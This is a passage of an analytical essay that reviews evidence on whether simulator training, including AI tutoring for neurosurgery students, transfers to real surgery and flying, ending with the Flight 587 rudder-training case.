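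So the coaching appears to have taught part of the skill and held back another part. Caution suits a beginner, because speed can be learned later but healthy brain tissue can't be put back. If the slowness persists, however, it becomes a simulator-specific habit that leaves tumour behind or prolongs operations. The study followed students for only five short attempts, so it can't show whether the slowness persists. Adding tumour removal to the feedback, and giving each measurement a lower limit as well as an upper one, would show whether the scoring was responsible.

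### Adding a human instructor

The 2023 paper recommends adding a live instructor or feedback during the operation. McGill Reporter's *Assessing unintended consequences in AI-based neurosurgical training* goes further, claiming the study shows that human instruction is still necessary to detect and compensate for such changes. An instructor might have prevented the slowing, but the analysis could not show this because it compared coached students with students who had no instructor of any kind.

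The McGill group then turned ICEMS, the program behind the expertise score, into a tutor that speaks during the operation. They compared it with in-person teaching in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (2024). The Neuro's announcement of the trial, *A new role for intelligent tutors powered by AI in brain surgery?*, reported that expert instruction alone led to poorer learning. However, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (2026), a systematic review, finds that in this trial and the 2022 one, AI tutoring was no worse than expert teaching on experts' ratings, but not consistently better.

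The instructors in the 2024 trial could not see the program's error data. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when instructors can. It randomly assigned 88 medical students to three kinds of teaching and analysed 87. In every group, ICEMS flagged an error when a measurement stayed more than one standard deviation from the expert benchmark for over a second. One group then heard the program's standard advice, a second heard a neurosurgical resident say the same words, and in the third a resident saw the alert and gave advice in his own words.

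The students did six practice operations, with feedback on the second to fifth, followed by a realistic operation without feedback. In the realistic operation, expertise scores averaged −0.35 with the program alone, −0.32 with the scripted resident and −0.14 with personalized advice. The group given personalized advice scored significantly higher than both others, though its difference from the scripted group was barely significant (p = 0.049). On the sixth practice operation, which also had no feedback, total scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Giglio and colleagues suggest that the students may have been tired.

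Personalized teaching therefore seems to help, but the trial leaves two doubts. One resident taught everyone in the third group, so the benefit may come more from a good teacher than from the method. Also, the same program scored the students and supplied the error data used to teach them.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) examines the simulator's records of the same students. Over four practice operations, students taught by the program alone triggered an average of 49 instructions each, compared with 41 in the scripted group and 26 in the personalized group. By the third operation, students with personalized teaching were also removing a smaller amount of healthy tissue than those taught by the program.

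The two papers' results for the realistic operation differ somewhat. ICEMS rated the personalized group lower than the program-only group on injury risk and bleeding risk, but the simulator's records of healthy tissue removed and blood lost showed no reliable difference between the groups. Groups of about 30 may be too small to detect a difference. But the program's risk ratings are also proxies, and here they favored the personalized group more clearly than the tissue and blood measurements did.

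Most of the newer tutor's six standard instructions also still tell trainees to do less of something. Only one tells them to do more, by using more force with the forceps. Davidovic and colleagues found no reliable differences between the groups in forceps force. They suggest that advice in both directions may have helped every group learn the right amount, and that the same approach could be used for the other measurements. The idea is sensible, but a lack of difference between groups is weak evidence for it.

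Neither 2025 paper analysed tumour removal or the speed of the dominant hand, so neither shows whether a human instructor fixes the problem found in 2023. By the sixth practice operation, the personalized group was pressing with the aspirator, the instrument that removes the tumour, about half as hard as at the start (0.08 newtons, down from 0.16), while the program-only group had barely changed (0.14). Pressing more lightly may be better technique, but it is some reason for concern because it may also be the same drift towards caution, taught more persuasively by a human instructor.

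The personalized group also reported more emotions such as frustration than the program-only group, and found the task more mentally demanding. Another McGill trial, listed by TrialX, is designed to test whether pausing the operation, with or without an expert demonstration video, makes the AI's feedback more effective.

*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (2026), a meta-analysis, concludes that real-time AI coaching may match human teaching for short-term technical performance in a simulator, but rates the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. All participants were medical students without surgical experience. None of the trials it covers establishes an effect on operating room performance, on how long the skills last, or on patients.

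## Whether high simulator scores predict good surgery

The McGill tutoring trials tested trainees only in the simulator. Other researchers have followed trainees into operations on pigs and patients, and their results conflict. Some asked whether the people with the highest simulator scores also operate best. Others compared operations by a simulator-trained group with those by an untrained group. These two approaches can give different answers because practice can improve everyone's surgery even if the scores don't predict who will operate best.

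### The same exercises with opposite results

MISTELS is a covered box in which trainees use real keyhole instruments while watching a screen. They move rings between pegs, cut a circle out of gauze, tighten a loop around a foam tube, and tie stitches in two ways. For each exercise,

score = time limit − time taken − penalties

The penalties cover faults such as cutting off the line, leaving a knot loose, or tearing the model off its base.

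In *Proving the Value of Simulation in Laparoscopic Surgery*, Fried, Feldman and colleagues (2004) gave the box test to 19 people at different stages of training. Within two weeks of the test, observers who did not know the scores rated each person freeing a patient's gallbladder from the liver. Scores and ratings correlated at 0.81, which means the scores account for about 66 percent of the variation in the ratings. The scores still predicted the ratings after the researchers adjusted for level of training.

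MISTELS became the manual part of the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS), a test that surgeons must pass for certification in the United States. In *The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery and LapVR evaluation metrics may not correlate* (2015), Steigerwald, Park and colleagues gave four FLS exercises to 14 first-year residents at the University of Manitoba, almost all new to keyhole surgery. Each resident did every exercise once and then removed a live pig's gallbladder. A surgeon who did not know the scores rated the operation on the GOALS scale, which gives one to five points each for depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, tissue handling and autonomy. The FLS scores explained none of the variation in these ratings.

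The residents also did five exercises on LapVR, a virtual-reality simulator. Its measurements explained between 5 and 49 percent of the variation in the ratings, depending on the exercise, but none of these results was statistically significant. The higher figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers fitted as many as four measurements at once to 14 people, and four measurements unrelated to the ratings would explain about 31 percent of the variation (4 ÷ 13) on average. The study therefore doesn't establish a link between LapVR scores and surgical performance, but it doesn't rule one out.

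Steigerwald and colleagues think FLS failed to predict the ratings because novices differ too little from one another. Steigerwald's earlier thesis, *Do Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) and LapVR Evaluation Metrics Predict Intra-Operative Performance?* (2013), supports this. It compared the FLS scores of 26 Manitoba residents with their GOALS ratings for gallbladder operations on patients.

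| Residents | Average FLS score | Average GOALS rating (standard deviation) | Variation in ratings explained by FLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 juniors | 190 | 11.5 (2.7) | 0.4% |
| 10 seniors | 286 | 20.7 (2.2) | 30.7%, not significant |
| All 26 | 227 | 15.0 (5.2) | 38.8% |

The published averages and standard deviations imply that about nine-tenths of the covariance between scores and ratings, on which their correlation depends, comes from the gap between juniors and seniors. The FLS score can distinguish a first-year resident from a fourth-year one, but staff already know each resident's year, and the score did not help rank the juniors.

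Another possible reason is that the juniors' skills changed between their simulator tests and their operations. The two were 149 days apart on average, compared with three days for the seniors, and the juniors performed about two other operations in between.

The narrow-range explanation also fits the 2015 study less well than it fits the thesis. The 14 first-year residents in the 2015 study had a standard deviation of 6.7 on the GOALS scale, compared with 5.2 for residents of all levels in the thesis. Their average was 21.5 out of 25, higher than the average for senior residents in the thesis. Four surgeons did the ratings, but only one rated each resident, so some of the spread in GOALS scores may reflect differences in how strict the raters were. Those differences would hide a real link between simulator scores and surgical skill.

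*The predictive value of aptitude assessment in laparoscopic surgery*, a meta-analysis of 34 studies, estimates the correlation between simulator-based assessment and skill in keyhole surgery at 0.64. Only six of those studies measured performance in an operating room.

### Why a weak correlation doesn't prove exploitation

With 14 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation among first-year residents were 0.5, a study of this size would find no significant correlation more than half the time. The Manitoba result of almost exactly zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.53 to 0.53.

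Unreliable measurements lower the correlation further:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the rating)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfectly repeatable measurement. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both measures have a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation would average 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is too low to be statistically significant with 14 people.

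Trainees also need practice to exploit a score, because they have to discover, knowingly or not, what raises it. The Manitoba residents attempted each exercise once, so they had little chance to do this. A score that measures skill poorly can fail to predict surgical performance even if no one exploits it.

The thesis suggests one case of a misleadingly good score. In the LapVR knot-tying exercise, juniors appeared to have a shorter path length than seniors for their weaker hand. Steigerwald suggests that juniors may have been ignoring that hand, which would shorten its path. The same effect is plausible on any simulator that scores each hand separately.

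But the numbers behind it can't be right. The table gives an average of 3.70 for juniors, 4.05 for seniors and 6.34 for everyone, and an overall average can't be higher than the averages of both groups. The juniors' average and standard deviation are identical to the seniors' figures for the needle-driving exercise, so someone probably copied them into the wrong place. Working back from the overall average gives about 7.8 for juniors, which is nearly twice the seniors' distance and close to the 8.0 that first-year residents averaged in the 2015 study. If the juniors' average was about 7.8, as seems likely, there is no longer evidence here that they gained by ignoring a hand.

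### Operations after simulator training

The best-known positive result comes from a Yale study, *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues, 2002). It randomly assigned 16 residents to standard training, either alone or with added practice on MIST-VR, an early virtual-reality simulator. In the chosen exercise, the trainee holds a virtual ball in place with one instrument and burns targets off it with the other, using a foot pedal to switch on the current.

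Four experienced surgeons set the benchmark for errors and economy of diathermy, which compares how long the trainee pressed the pedal with the shortest time needed. Residents had to reach it with both hands on two consecutive attempts, which took them three to eight sessions of about an hour each. The instructors told them that speed was not a major part of the training.

Every resident then freed a patient's gallbladder from the liver in a real operation. Two surgeons who did not know which residents had trained on the simulator reviewed the videos for eight defined errors, such as burning the wrong tissue or making no progress.

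| Result | Simulator-trained | Standard training only |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per operation | 1.19 | 7.38 |
| Gallbladder injuries, total | 1 | 5 |
| Burns to other tissue, total | 1 | 5 |
| Takeovers by the supervising surgeon, total | 0 | 6 |

The trained residents were also 29 percent faster, but this difference was not significant. Speed affects the error counts because the reviewers recorded each type of error at most once a minute, so more errors could be recorded in a longer operation. The untrained residents took about 1.4 times as long, but after adjusting for that, they would still have more than four times as many errors per minute.

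This is strong evidence against the idea that practising for a simulator score must make surgeons careless. It is weaker evidence about whether higher scores predict better surgery, because all the trained residents met the same benchmark and the team did not test whether those with better simulator scores made fewer errors in the operation. The control group had no extra practice, and an investigator supervised every simulator session, so coaching may account for some of the benefit.

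Other trials also found benefits from simulator training. The 2022 meta-analysis *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* found one other gallbladder trial that counted errors, using the same eight definitions. That trial followed 13 participants through their first ten operations, and the simulator-trained group made fewer errors. The 2013 literature review *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence during surgical training* describes another randomized trial, in which 20 trainees operated on patients before and after the training period. Those who trained on a simulator improved in time, errors and economy of movement.

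*Does training novices to criteria…* (Hogle, Widmann and colleagues, 2008) reports a less encouraging result. All 21 first-year residents in the study removed gallbladders from pigs. Ten then trained on the LapSim simulator until they met its criteria, and all 21 operated on pigs again. Of the five GOALS ratings, only depth perception improved significantly in the trained group, although the other four changed in the same direction. Hogle and colleagues doubted that the basic LapSim programme was worth the time.

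#### Efficiency and tissue handling

If simulator practice taught people to hurry, expert raters should see them work more efficiently but handle tissue more roughly. *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance of live laparoscopic surgery* (Ohtake, Makiyama and colleagues, 2021) allows a rough check of this. Six urology residents trained on a simulator called LapPASS and six did not. Each of the 12 then removed a pig's kidney, and a surgeon who did not know which group they were in rated them.

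| GOALS rating (1 to 5) | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Depth perception | 3.67 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| Tissue handling | 3.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Use of both hands | 3.67 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| Autonomy | 2.83 | 2.67 | 0.17 |

Only the difference in efficiency was significant (p = 0.030), and it would not remain so after correcting for testing five ratings. Added up over six residents, the trained group's lead was six rating points for efficiency and four for tissue handling. That two-point gap is too small to conclude that training improved efficiency but left tissue handling unchanged. Depth perception had the same average difference as efficiency but was not significant because individual ratings varied more. Operating times did not differ reliably either, so these results don't suggest that the trained residents were rushing.

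Ohtake and colleagues also did not assign residents at random. The trained residents came from the university hospital and the others from a related hospital. At the start, the trained group's median score on the simulated kidney operation was 0, against 59 for the other group, and the groups may have differed in other ways too. The median was 0 because the simulator stops the exercise and gives zero after excessive bleeding. This rule is a sensible protection against exploitation, since a trainee can't make up for a severe bleed by working quickly.

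*Immersive Extended Reality (I-XR) in Medical and Nursing for Skill Competency and Knowledge Acquisition*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a German trial that compared 40 medical students who trained on box and virtual-reality simulators with 20 who did not train. When both groups later removed the gallbladder from a dead pig, the trained students took 24 percent less time, made 22 percent fewer movements and had a 20 percent shorter path length. But expert ratings on GOALS and a similar scale did not differ reliably between the groups.

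The trained students had therefore improved at what simulators usually measure, but experts could not reliably see an improvement. The AI-tutored students showed a similar gap between scores and overall ratings. In the German trial, the ratings slightly favoured training, so there is no sign that quality fell as students got faster. Training may have improved only some aspects of their performance.

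### What video-game experience adds to a score

Hogle and colleagues noticed that the residents who learned fastest on LapSim were all current or former video-game players. Those residents did not operate better later. This is weak evidence that the simulator rewards gaming skill, because the team followed only six residents into real operations, and with six people a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

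The result is also less surprising because everyone practised until they met the same criteria. The fast learners reached that level sooner but did not necessarily go beyond it, so there is little reason to expect them to operate better afterwards. Likewise, *Should surgical novices trade their retractors for joysticks* (2008) reports that experienced gamers needed less time to acquire skills on MIST-VR.

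In *Baseline characteristics in laparoscopic simulator performance*, Oussi, Renman and colleagues (2021) had 47 medical students do the ball-and-pedal exercise on MIST-VR three times and rate their own gaming experience. The table shows the share of the variation in each measurement that gaming experience explained.

| Measurement | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1% | 2% | 0% |
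| Total time | 4% | 6% | 1% |
| Economy of movement | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Economy of diathermy | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| Pedal pressed while the hook touched nothing | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| Pedal pressed while the hook touched the ball | 21% | 14% | 8% |

The differences in the last three rows are significant on the first two attempts but not on the third. Gamers seem to have started out better at coordinating the foot pedal with the hook, and a little practice largely removed the advantage. All three measurements depend on when the student presses the pedal, so they amount to one finding, which the total score doesn't show.

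A larger study did find an effect on total scores. According to the review *A Tree Must Be Bent While It Is Young*, video-game expertise and several measures of self-confidence predicted higher first-time scores among 279 medical students new to virtual-reality keyhole simulators. The effect may have been too small for Oussi and colleagues to detect in their smaller group, and the two studies may also have used different simulators.

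Economy of diathermy was one of the two measurements in the Yale benchmark, so a gamer might have met the benchmark in fewer sessions. But the gamers' advantage shrank within three attempts, and the Yale residents trained for at least three sessions. The risk is greater when a programme selects surgeons on a single first attempt, as some surgeons have proposed, because it could reject people who would have caught up within an hour.

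### Counting errors and requiring consistency

Simulation researchers respond to the disappointing results by arguing that many programmes measure the wrong things and let trainees stop too soon. Gallagher, Ritter and colleagues (2005), in *Virtual Reality Simulation for the Operating Room*, called for training to proficiency instead. *Metric-Based Simulation Training to Proficiency for Endovascular Thrombectomy in Ischemic Stroke* (2022) argues that simulation without detailed measurements and benchmarks is "no better than an interesting educational experience". In the approach it describes, experienced practitioners agree on the measurements and set the benchmark, and trainees may not treat patients until they reach it.

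Counting defined errors makes some forms of exploitation harder, because reviewers can check whether a burn occurred, whereas a short path length may reflect skill or a skipped step. In the Yale trial, the reviewers agreed on 91 percent of their observations. But an error count covers only listed errors that the simulator can reproduce.

Requiring two good attempts in a row makes a lucky pass less likely, but how much less depends on how many attempts the trainee makes. Suppose a trainee who is not yet competent has a 30 percent chance of reaching the benchmark on any attempt. If one success is enough, the trainee has a 97 percent chance of passing within ten attempts. Requiring two in a row reduces this to about 50 percent, which is still a high rate of false passes. A programme could require a longer run or test again on another day.

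In the Yale trial, residents who trained to an error-based benchmark made far fewer errors when operating on patients. This supports the approach as a whole but does not show that the benchmark or the error counting was responsible. The LapSim residents also trained to preset criteria and gained little, so training to a criterion is not enough by itself. FLS scores include penalties for errors, yet this kind of score predicted surgical ratings at McGill and not among the Manitoba novices.

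The Yale exercise may have worked better because it closely matched the operation. Residents practised holding a target with one hand and burning with the other, and then did much the same thing to a gallbladder. The choice of outcome may matter too, because counting errors minute by minute can pick up differences that a five-point rating misses.

A randomized trial could separate these explanations by giving one group an error benchmark, another a time benchmark and a third no target, while keeping the exercise, hours and coaching the same for all three. If the error-benchmark group made fewer errors in real operations, the case for error-based benchmarks would be much stronger.

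## Student pilots who practise on desktop simulators

Unlike surgical trainees, who usually practise with an instructor, a score, or both, many student pilots practise at home with neither, using a flight program on an ordinary computer. Flight instructors complain that this teaches simulator-specific habits, which they have to correct in the aircraft. Yet most experiments find that simulator practice helps beginners learn to fly. Both could be right, because the experiments mainly measure how quickly students reach a standard, and students can reach it despite having bad habits.

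### What instructors report

For *Exploring the adoption of desktop simulators in pilot training* (2022), Marques, Carim Junior and colleagues studied a flight school in Brisbane, Australia. Marques spent eight months there and took five flying lessons. The team interviewed five students, three instructors and three managers.

Staff blamed desktop practice for three habits. The study did not test what causes them, but the equipment offers a plausible cause for each:

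- Watching the instruments instead of looking outside. A single monitor shows only a narrow view ahead, while the instrument panel takes up much of the screen and gives exact numbers.
- Not trimming. Trim is an adjustment that relieves the pilot of having to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. In a light aircraft the pressure is tiring, and it fades as the pilot trims. A spring-centred joystick takes little effort to hold, and its springs push back the same way whether or not the simulated aircraft is in trim.
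- Using too much force on the controls. In flight, the controls get heavier as the aircraft speeds up, and the pilot's body feels every abrupt movement. A joystick feels the same at any speed and a desk chair stays still, so nothing discourages rough handling.

Some pilots say the same about themselves. An article from AOPA, a US pilots' association, quotes Mike Davidson, who spent about 100 hours on a simulator before his first lessons and then found his "head inside on the instruments". He could recall no other habit that his instructor had to correct. At the Brisbane school, one manager often covers the instruments to make such students look outside.

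Marques and colleagues suspect that staff blame simulators for ordinary beginners' mistakes, partly because staff resist new technology. Marques had never used a simulator, but her instructor told her that she looked down too much and handled the controls roughly. Other students without simulator experience also looked down. When a former military pilot was rough with the controls, an instructor put it down to adjusting to a new type of aircraft and did not call it a bad habit.

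This is a good reason to question the instructors' explanation, but simulators may still contribute to the problem. Even if most beginners look down too much, 100 hours of looking down at home could make the habit harder to break. Marques's own experience with trimming supports the instructors. She found it easy to remember to trim because the pressure on the controls was uncomfortable, and a joystick doesn't provide that reminder.

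### Practice with and without flight controls

Dennis and Harris (1998), in *Computer-based simulation as an adjunct to Ab initio flight training*, compared three groups of beginners. One practised on a desktop flight program with realistic flight controls, one used the same program with only the cursor and function keys, and one had no computer training. All three then flew basic manoeuvres in a real aircraft, and both computer-trained groups flew better than the untrained one.

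Pressing keys can't teach students how hard to pull on a control column, so the keyboard group must have gained something else. Dennis and Harris conclude that desktop programs do not help with the physical skill of handling an aircraft. *Use of Simulation in Visual Flight Training*, by Goetz, Harrison and Robertson, reports Dennis and Harris's argument that students had learned the concept of each manoeuvre and what to expect, so they had less to cope with in the air. For example, someone who has practised levelling off from a climb on a keyboard already knows to lower the nose and then reduce power.

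It is uncertain whether both trained groups had a lower mental workload in the aircraft than the untrained group. Goetz and colleagues write that they did, but the abstract of the 1998 paper reports lower workload only for the students who had used flight controls. If only those students had it, lower workload can't explain why the keyboard group also flew better.

If desktop controls taught students rough handling, the group that used them in the experiment should have flown worse than the keyboard group, but the abstract reports no such disadvantage. However, practising with realistic controls in an organised experiment may teach different habits from months of practising alone with a cheap joystick.

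Two other studies also found no harm from practising before flying. In Callender, Dornan and colleagues (2009), *Transfer of Skills from Microsoft Flight Simulator X to an Aircraft*, beginners worked through the lessons that come with the simulator. They and nine students who had not done the lessons then learned six manoeuvres in a light aircraft. The number of attempts each group needed suggests that the lessons helped.

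Goetz and colleagues gave 12 students three hours in a more elaborate training device before their first flight. These students flew solo after an average of 17.1 hours in the aircraft, compared with 17.4 hours for 134 other students at the same university. With only 12 students, the study could easily have missed a real difference of two hours in either direction.

### The Embry-Riddle study, task by task

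An overall average can't show whether practice helps with some parts of flying and harms others. Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty (2006), in *Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots*, measured 34 tasks separately at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Their device was much more realistic than a desktop simulator, with a real Cessna cockpit, a 220-degree outside view, and controls that pushed back as they do in flight.

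The university randomly assigned beginners to train either partly in the device or entirely in the aircraft. The results cover 20 students who used the device and 18 who trained only in the aircraft. Students in the device group had to perform each task to the official test standard in the device before trying it in the air. Instructors counted the attempts each student needed to meet the standard in the aircraft.

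The table gives the transfer effectiveness ratio for every task, which here means attempts saved in the aircraft for each attempt in the device.

| Type of task | Statistically significant saving | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures and radio | Before-takeoff check 0.82; radio and navigation services 0.82; taxiing 0.77; parking and securing 0.74; cockpit management 0.72; preflight inspection 0.64; engine start 0.59 | – |
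| Takeoffs and landings | Traffic patterns 2.19; normal landing 2.10; emergency approach 0.69; normal takeoff 0.57; go-around 0.51; forward slip 0.48 | Soft-field landing 0.32; short-field landing 0.27; short-field takeoff 0.13; soft-field takeoff 0.06 |
| Slow flight, stalls and steep turns | Slow flight 0.38; power-on stall 0.34; steep turns 0.32; power-off stall 0.27 | – |
| Manoeuvres around points on the ground | – | S-turns 0.53; rectangular course 0.32; turns around a point 0.20 |
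| Finding the way | – | Lost procedures 0.18; navigation systems 0.10; pilotage and dead reckoning 0.09; diversion −0.02 |
| Flying by instruments alone | Turns to headings 0.30 | Climbs 0.10; straight and level 0.09; recovery from unusual attitudes 0.09; descents 0.05 |
| Equipment failures | – | Malfunctions 0.41 |

The device group needed an average of 5.1 attempts at a normal landing in the aircraft, compared with 20.8 for the aircraft-only group. Chance would account for only about two of the 18 significant results.

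Diversion, which means changing course to a different airport mid-flight, is the only task with a negative ratio. Macchiarella and colleagues suggest this is because the simulated landscape had too few landmarks, but the result is too weak to count as negative transfer. Both groups averaged 1.5 attempts, and the device group did slightly better on the logarithmic scale the researchers used for their significance tests. The researchers also filled gaps in the data with group averages, and diversion was one of the four tasks with most of the gaps.

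Several other ratios are close to zero, including those for soft-field takeoffs and most of the instrument tasks. The researchers think the device failed to reproduce the air currents that make it hard to hold a steady course. They also blame its poor low-altitude scenery for the lack of significant savings on manoeuvres around points on the ground. Students must watch the ground during these manoeuvres, so a habit of staring at the instruments should hurt their performance most here. All three ratios for these manoeuvres are positive, which is mild evidence against such a habit in this group.

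Macchiarella, Brady and Lyon report in *An Application of High Fidelity FTDs for Ab Initio Pilot Training* that 52 students enrolled in the same experiment, so 14 are missing from the results. The device group was supposed to do 60 percent of its training in the device but did only 45.5 percent there, because instructors added training just before the final test. If the instructors added only flying and cut no device time, students in this group flew about 50 hours instead of the planned 28.

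The paper doesn't report what the extra training covered. Instructors may have been cautious about a new course, since they were responsible for getting their students through the test. They may also have seen weaknesses that the count of attempts missed. Either way, the course saved less flying than the ratios suggest.

### What a positive total can hide

The averages for all 34 tasks add up to about 149 attempts in the aircraft for the aircraft-only group and about 75 for the device group, a saving of 74. Normal landings and traffic patterns account for nearly a third of the saving. If the device had seriously harmed students' ability to divert, so that they needed 3 attempts instead of 1.5, the total saving would still be about 72. A flight school that looked only at the total would see an excellent result, even though its students had become much worse at diverting, which they may need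 to do when the weather worsens.

Task-by-task results would show this problem, but they can fail to show a bad visual scan. The standards for many tasks specify an altitude, heading or speed, and a student can hold all three by watching the instruments. Looking outside matters most when another aircraft is on a collision course, which may never happen during training. An examiner might notice that a student rarely looks up, but if the student passes at the usual time, the hours and attempts saved will be the same as for a student with a good scan.

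The habit of watching the instruments could help students on the test. Macchiarella and colleagues suggest that the device group did better at slow flight and stalls because these students had learned to pay more attention to the instruments. They also suggest that the students may have learned to switch more efficiently between the instruments and the view outside, which would be a real improvement. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not track where students looked.

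A fairer test of the instructors' complaint would be to randomly assign beginners to practise at home or not, then record their eye movements in the aircraft. A cheaper version would replace the eye recordings with the Brisbane manager's method of covering the instruments. If the students who had practised at home held their altitude worse than the others with the instruments covered, this would be good evidence of a harmful habit, even if they had passed every test sooner.

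### Headsets and frame rates

Newer equipment could remove some of these habits and create others. A virtual-reality headset, for example, lets a student look around instead of staring at one monitor. Only tests in an aircraft can show which habits carry over, and such tests are rare. In *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020) found 26 studies of simulator transfer published since 2004, only 10 of which tested people in a real aircraft. The other 16 tested them in a simulator, so a habit that works in both the training simulator and the test simulator would look like skill.

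In the preprint *Virtual Reality Flight Simulation*, Somerville, Lynar and colleagues (2026) also tested students in a simulator. Undergraduates practised a square flight pattern in a headset, without coaching. The researchers tested 60 of them before this practice and a different 46 after it, on a flat screen with the same software and controls. The score was the percentage of time a student kept altitude, speed, and heading or bank angle within official limits. It averaged 16.4 percent before practice and 33.4 percent after.

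The students clearly got better at the exercise, but some of the gain may have come from getting used to the joystick and the pattern. The study had no group that practised on a flat screen, so it can't show that the headset helped. Somerville and colleagues acknowledge that tests in a second simulator can overestimate how much people would improve in an aircraft. They also report that effects in earlier headset studies ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

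During the study, participants leaned forward and made unusual head movements. Somerville and colleagues think the participants were probably compensating for the headset, either because the instruments were hard to read or because it caused unpleasant sensations. The researchers worry that beginners could carry such habits into the aircraft. This is only a conjecture, since the participants never flew one, and the preprint reports no count of the movements or test of their cause.

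There is even less evidence on frame rate, the number of new images a simulator draws each second. Kim and Kirollos (2026), in *Effect of simulator frame rate on pilot training for high-speed fighter aircraft*, calculate that at 60 images per second, a fighter flying at 1.6 times the speed of sound moves about 9 metres between images. Their review describes an experiment in which people watching fast objects at this rate learned to predict the missing movement. Kim and Kirollos suggest that pilots could learn similar strategies in a simulator and then perform worse in a real aircraft.

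The studies Kim and Kirollos reviewed mostly measured simple tasks such as tracking a target, and performance usually stopped improving before the frame rate reached 35 images per second. They found no studies of frame rate in flight simulation, and none that measured its effect on transfer. They may have missed some, because they looked at only the first two or three accessible articles from each search and then followed up references. Even if they are right about fighters, the problem is probably smaller for student pilots, because a light aircraft at 100 knots moves less than a metre between images at 60 images per second.

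## American Airlines Flight 587 and an unrealistic simulator exercise

An instructor can correct a student pilot's bad simulator habits, but an airline pilot may carry such a habit unnoticed for years. This may have happened to the first officer of American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600 that crashed in New York on 12 November 2001, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), lists two contributing factors: the design of the aircraft's rudder system and the airline's upset-recovery training, which taught pilots to regain control of an aircraft that has pitched or banked far beyond normal angles.

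### The accident

Pilots normally roll an aircraft by turning the control wheel, which moves panels on the wings. The pedals move the rudder, a hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. Airline pilots seldom use the rudder in flight except to line up with the runway in a crosswind or to keep the aircraft straight after an engine failure.

Flight 587 took off 1 minute 40 seconds behind a Boeing 747, and the spacing met the rules. Large aircraft leave swirling air behind them, called wake turbulence. The first officer, who was flying, had asked the captain whether he was happy with the distance.

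- **9:15:36.** The aircraft met mild wake turbulence. The first officer turned the wheel rapidly from side to side, up to 37 degrees, but made no deliberate rudder input.
- **9:15:51.** It met the wake again, about as mildly, while banked 23 degrees to the left. Left alone, it would have rolled about 10 degrees further. The first officer turned the wheel 64 degrees to the right and applied full right rudder.
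- **The next 6.5 seconds.** He went to full left rudder, then right, left and right again. The captain asked "you all right?" and told him to "hang onto it".
- **9:15:58.** The tail fin broke off. The engines separated soon afterwards.

Each reversal increased the sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft was moving sideways through the air, which increased the force on the fin. The fin was required to withstand 1.5 times its "limit load", the largest load expected in service, and it broke at about twice the limit load. The NTSB calculated that the wake did not contribute to the dangerous sideslip. If the first officer had stopped moving the pedals at any point before the fin broke, the aircraft would have straightened itself out.

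The first officer may not have realized that he was causing the motion. Rudder rolls an airliner indirectly. The nose swings, the aircraft starts to slip sideways, and the slip rolls it. The roll therefore arrives late and can continue after the pilot has reversed the pedals. A pilot who mistakes it for more turbulence will push the opposite pedal, which causes the next roll. Even after the fin had broken off, the first officer said "we're stuck in it" and the captain told him to "get out of it".

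### What the simulator taught

American Airlines developed its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in 1996, after a review of airline accidents found that loss of control was the leading cause. Pilots attended 6.5 hours of classes and later practised in a simulator. In one exercise, the instructor told them they were taking off behind a heavy jet and gave the usual wake warning. After some light turbulence, the instructor pressed a button that rolled the simulated aircraft about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other.

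To produce such a steep bank, the simulator disabled the wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed, then restored their effect over 1.3 seconds. By then the aircraft was rolling fast enough to continue to 90 degrees or more. Pilots did not know that the controls were disabled, and instructors told them to react quickly.

To the pilot, the wake seemed to be overpowering the controls. A pilot who responded with full wheel and full rudder would see nothing happen, then see the aircraft recover while still holding both, and would naturally conclude that the large inputs had worked. A habit of using large inputs learned this way would be simulator-specific rather than score exploitation, because it would come from how American programmed the exercise.

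In December 2002, six pilots repeated the exercise for the investigation. On their first attempt, all of them used full wheel and some rudder, and three kept the bank below 90 degrees. The NTSB's statement that no control input could prevent a 90-degree roll is slightly too strong. The pilots then tried four techniques, ranging from partial wheel without rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for all four, so full rudder made almost no difference. But a pilot who always used full rudder would never find that out, because using it had no bad consequences in the exercise.

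In a real aircraft, large rudder inputs at this speed throw the aircraft and everyone in it sideways, and a training simulator can't reproduce that force. The NTSB criticized the exercise for encouraging rudder use without portraying the build-up of sideslip and side load. Pilots therefore got no warning of the stress they would be putting on a real fin. The simulator also let them push the pedals further than a real aircraft allows. At 240 knots, the real aircraft stops the pedals at 7.9 degrees, but the six pilots reached between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees.

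The pilots would not have recognised the danger from their general knowledge either. Engineers calculate a limit called the design manoeuvring speed for a single full control input, followed by a return to steady flight. But an American Airlines manager told investigators that most of the airline's pilots thought alternating full rudder was safe below that speed. Flight 587 was below it when the fin broke.

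The exercise resembled the start of the accident closely:

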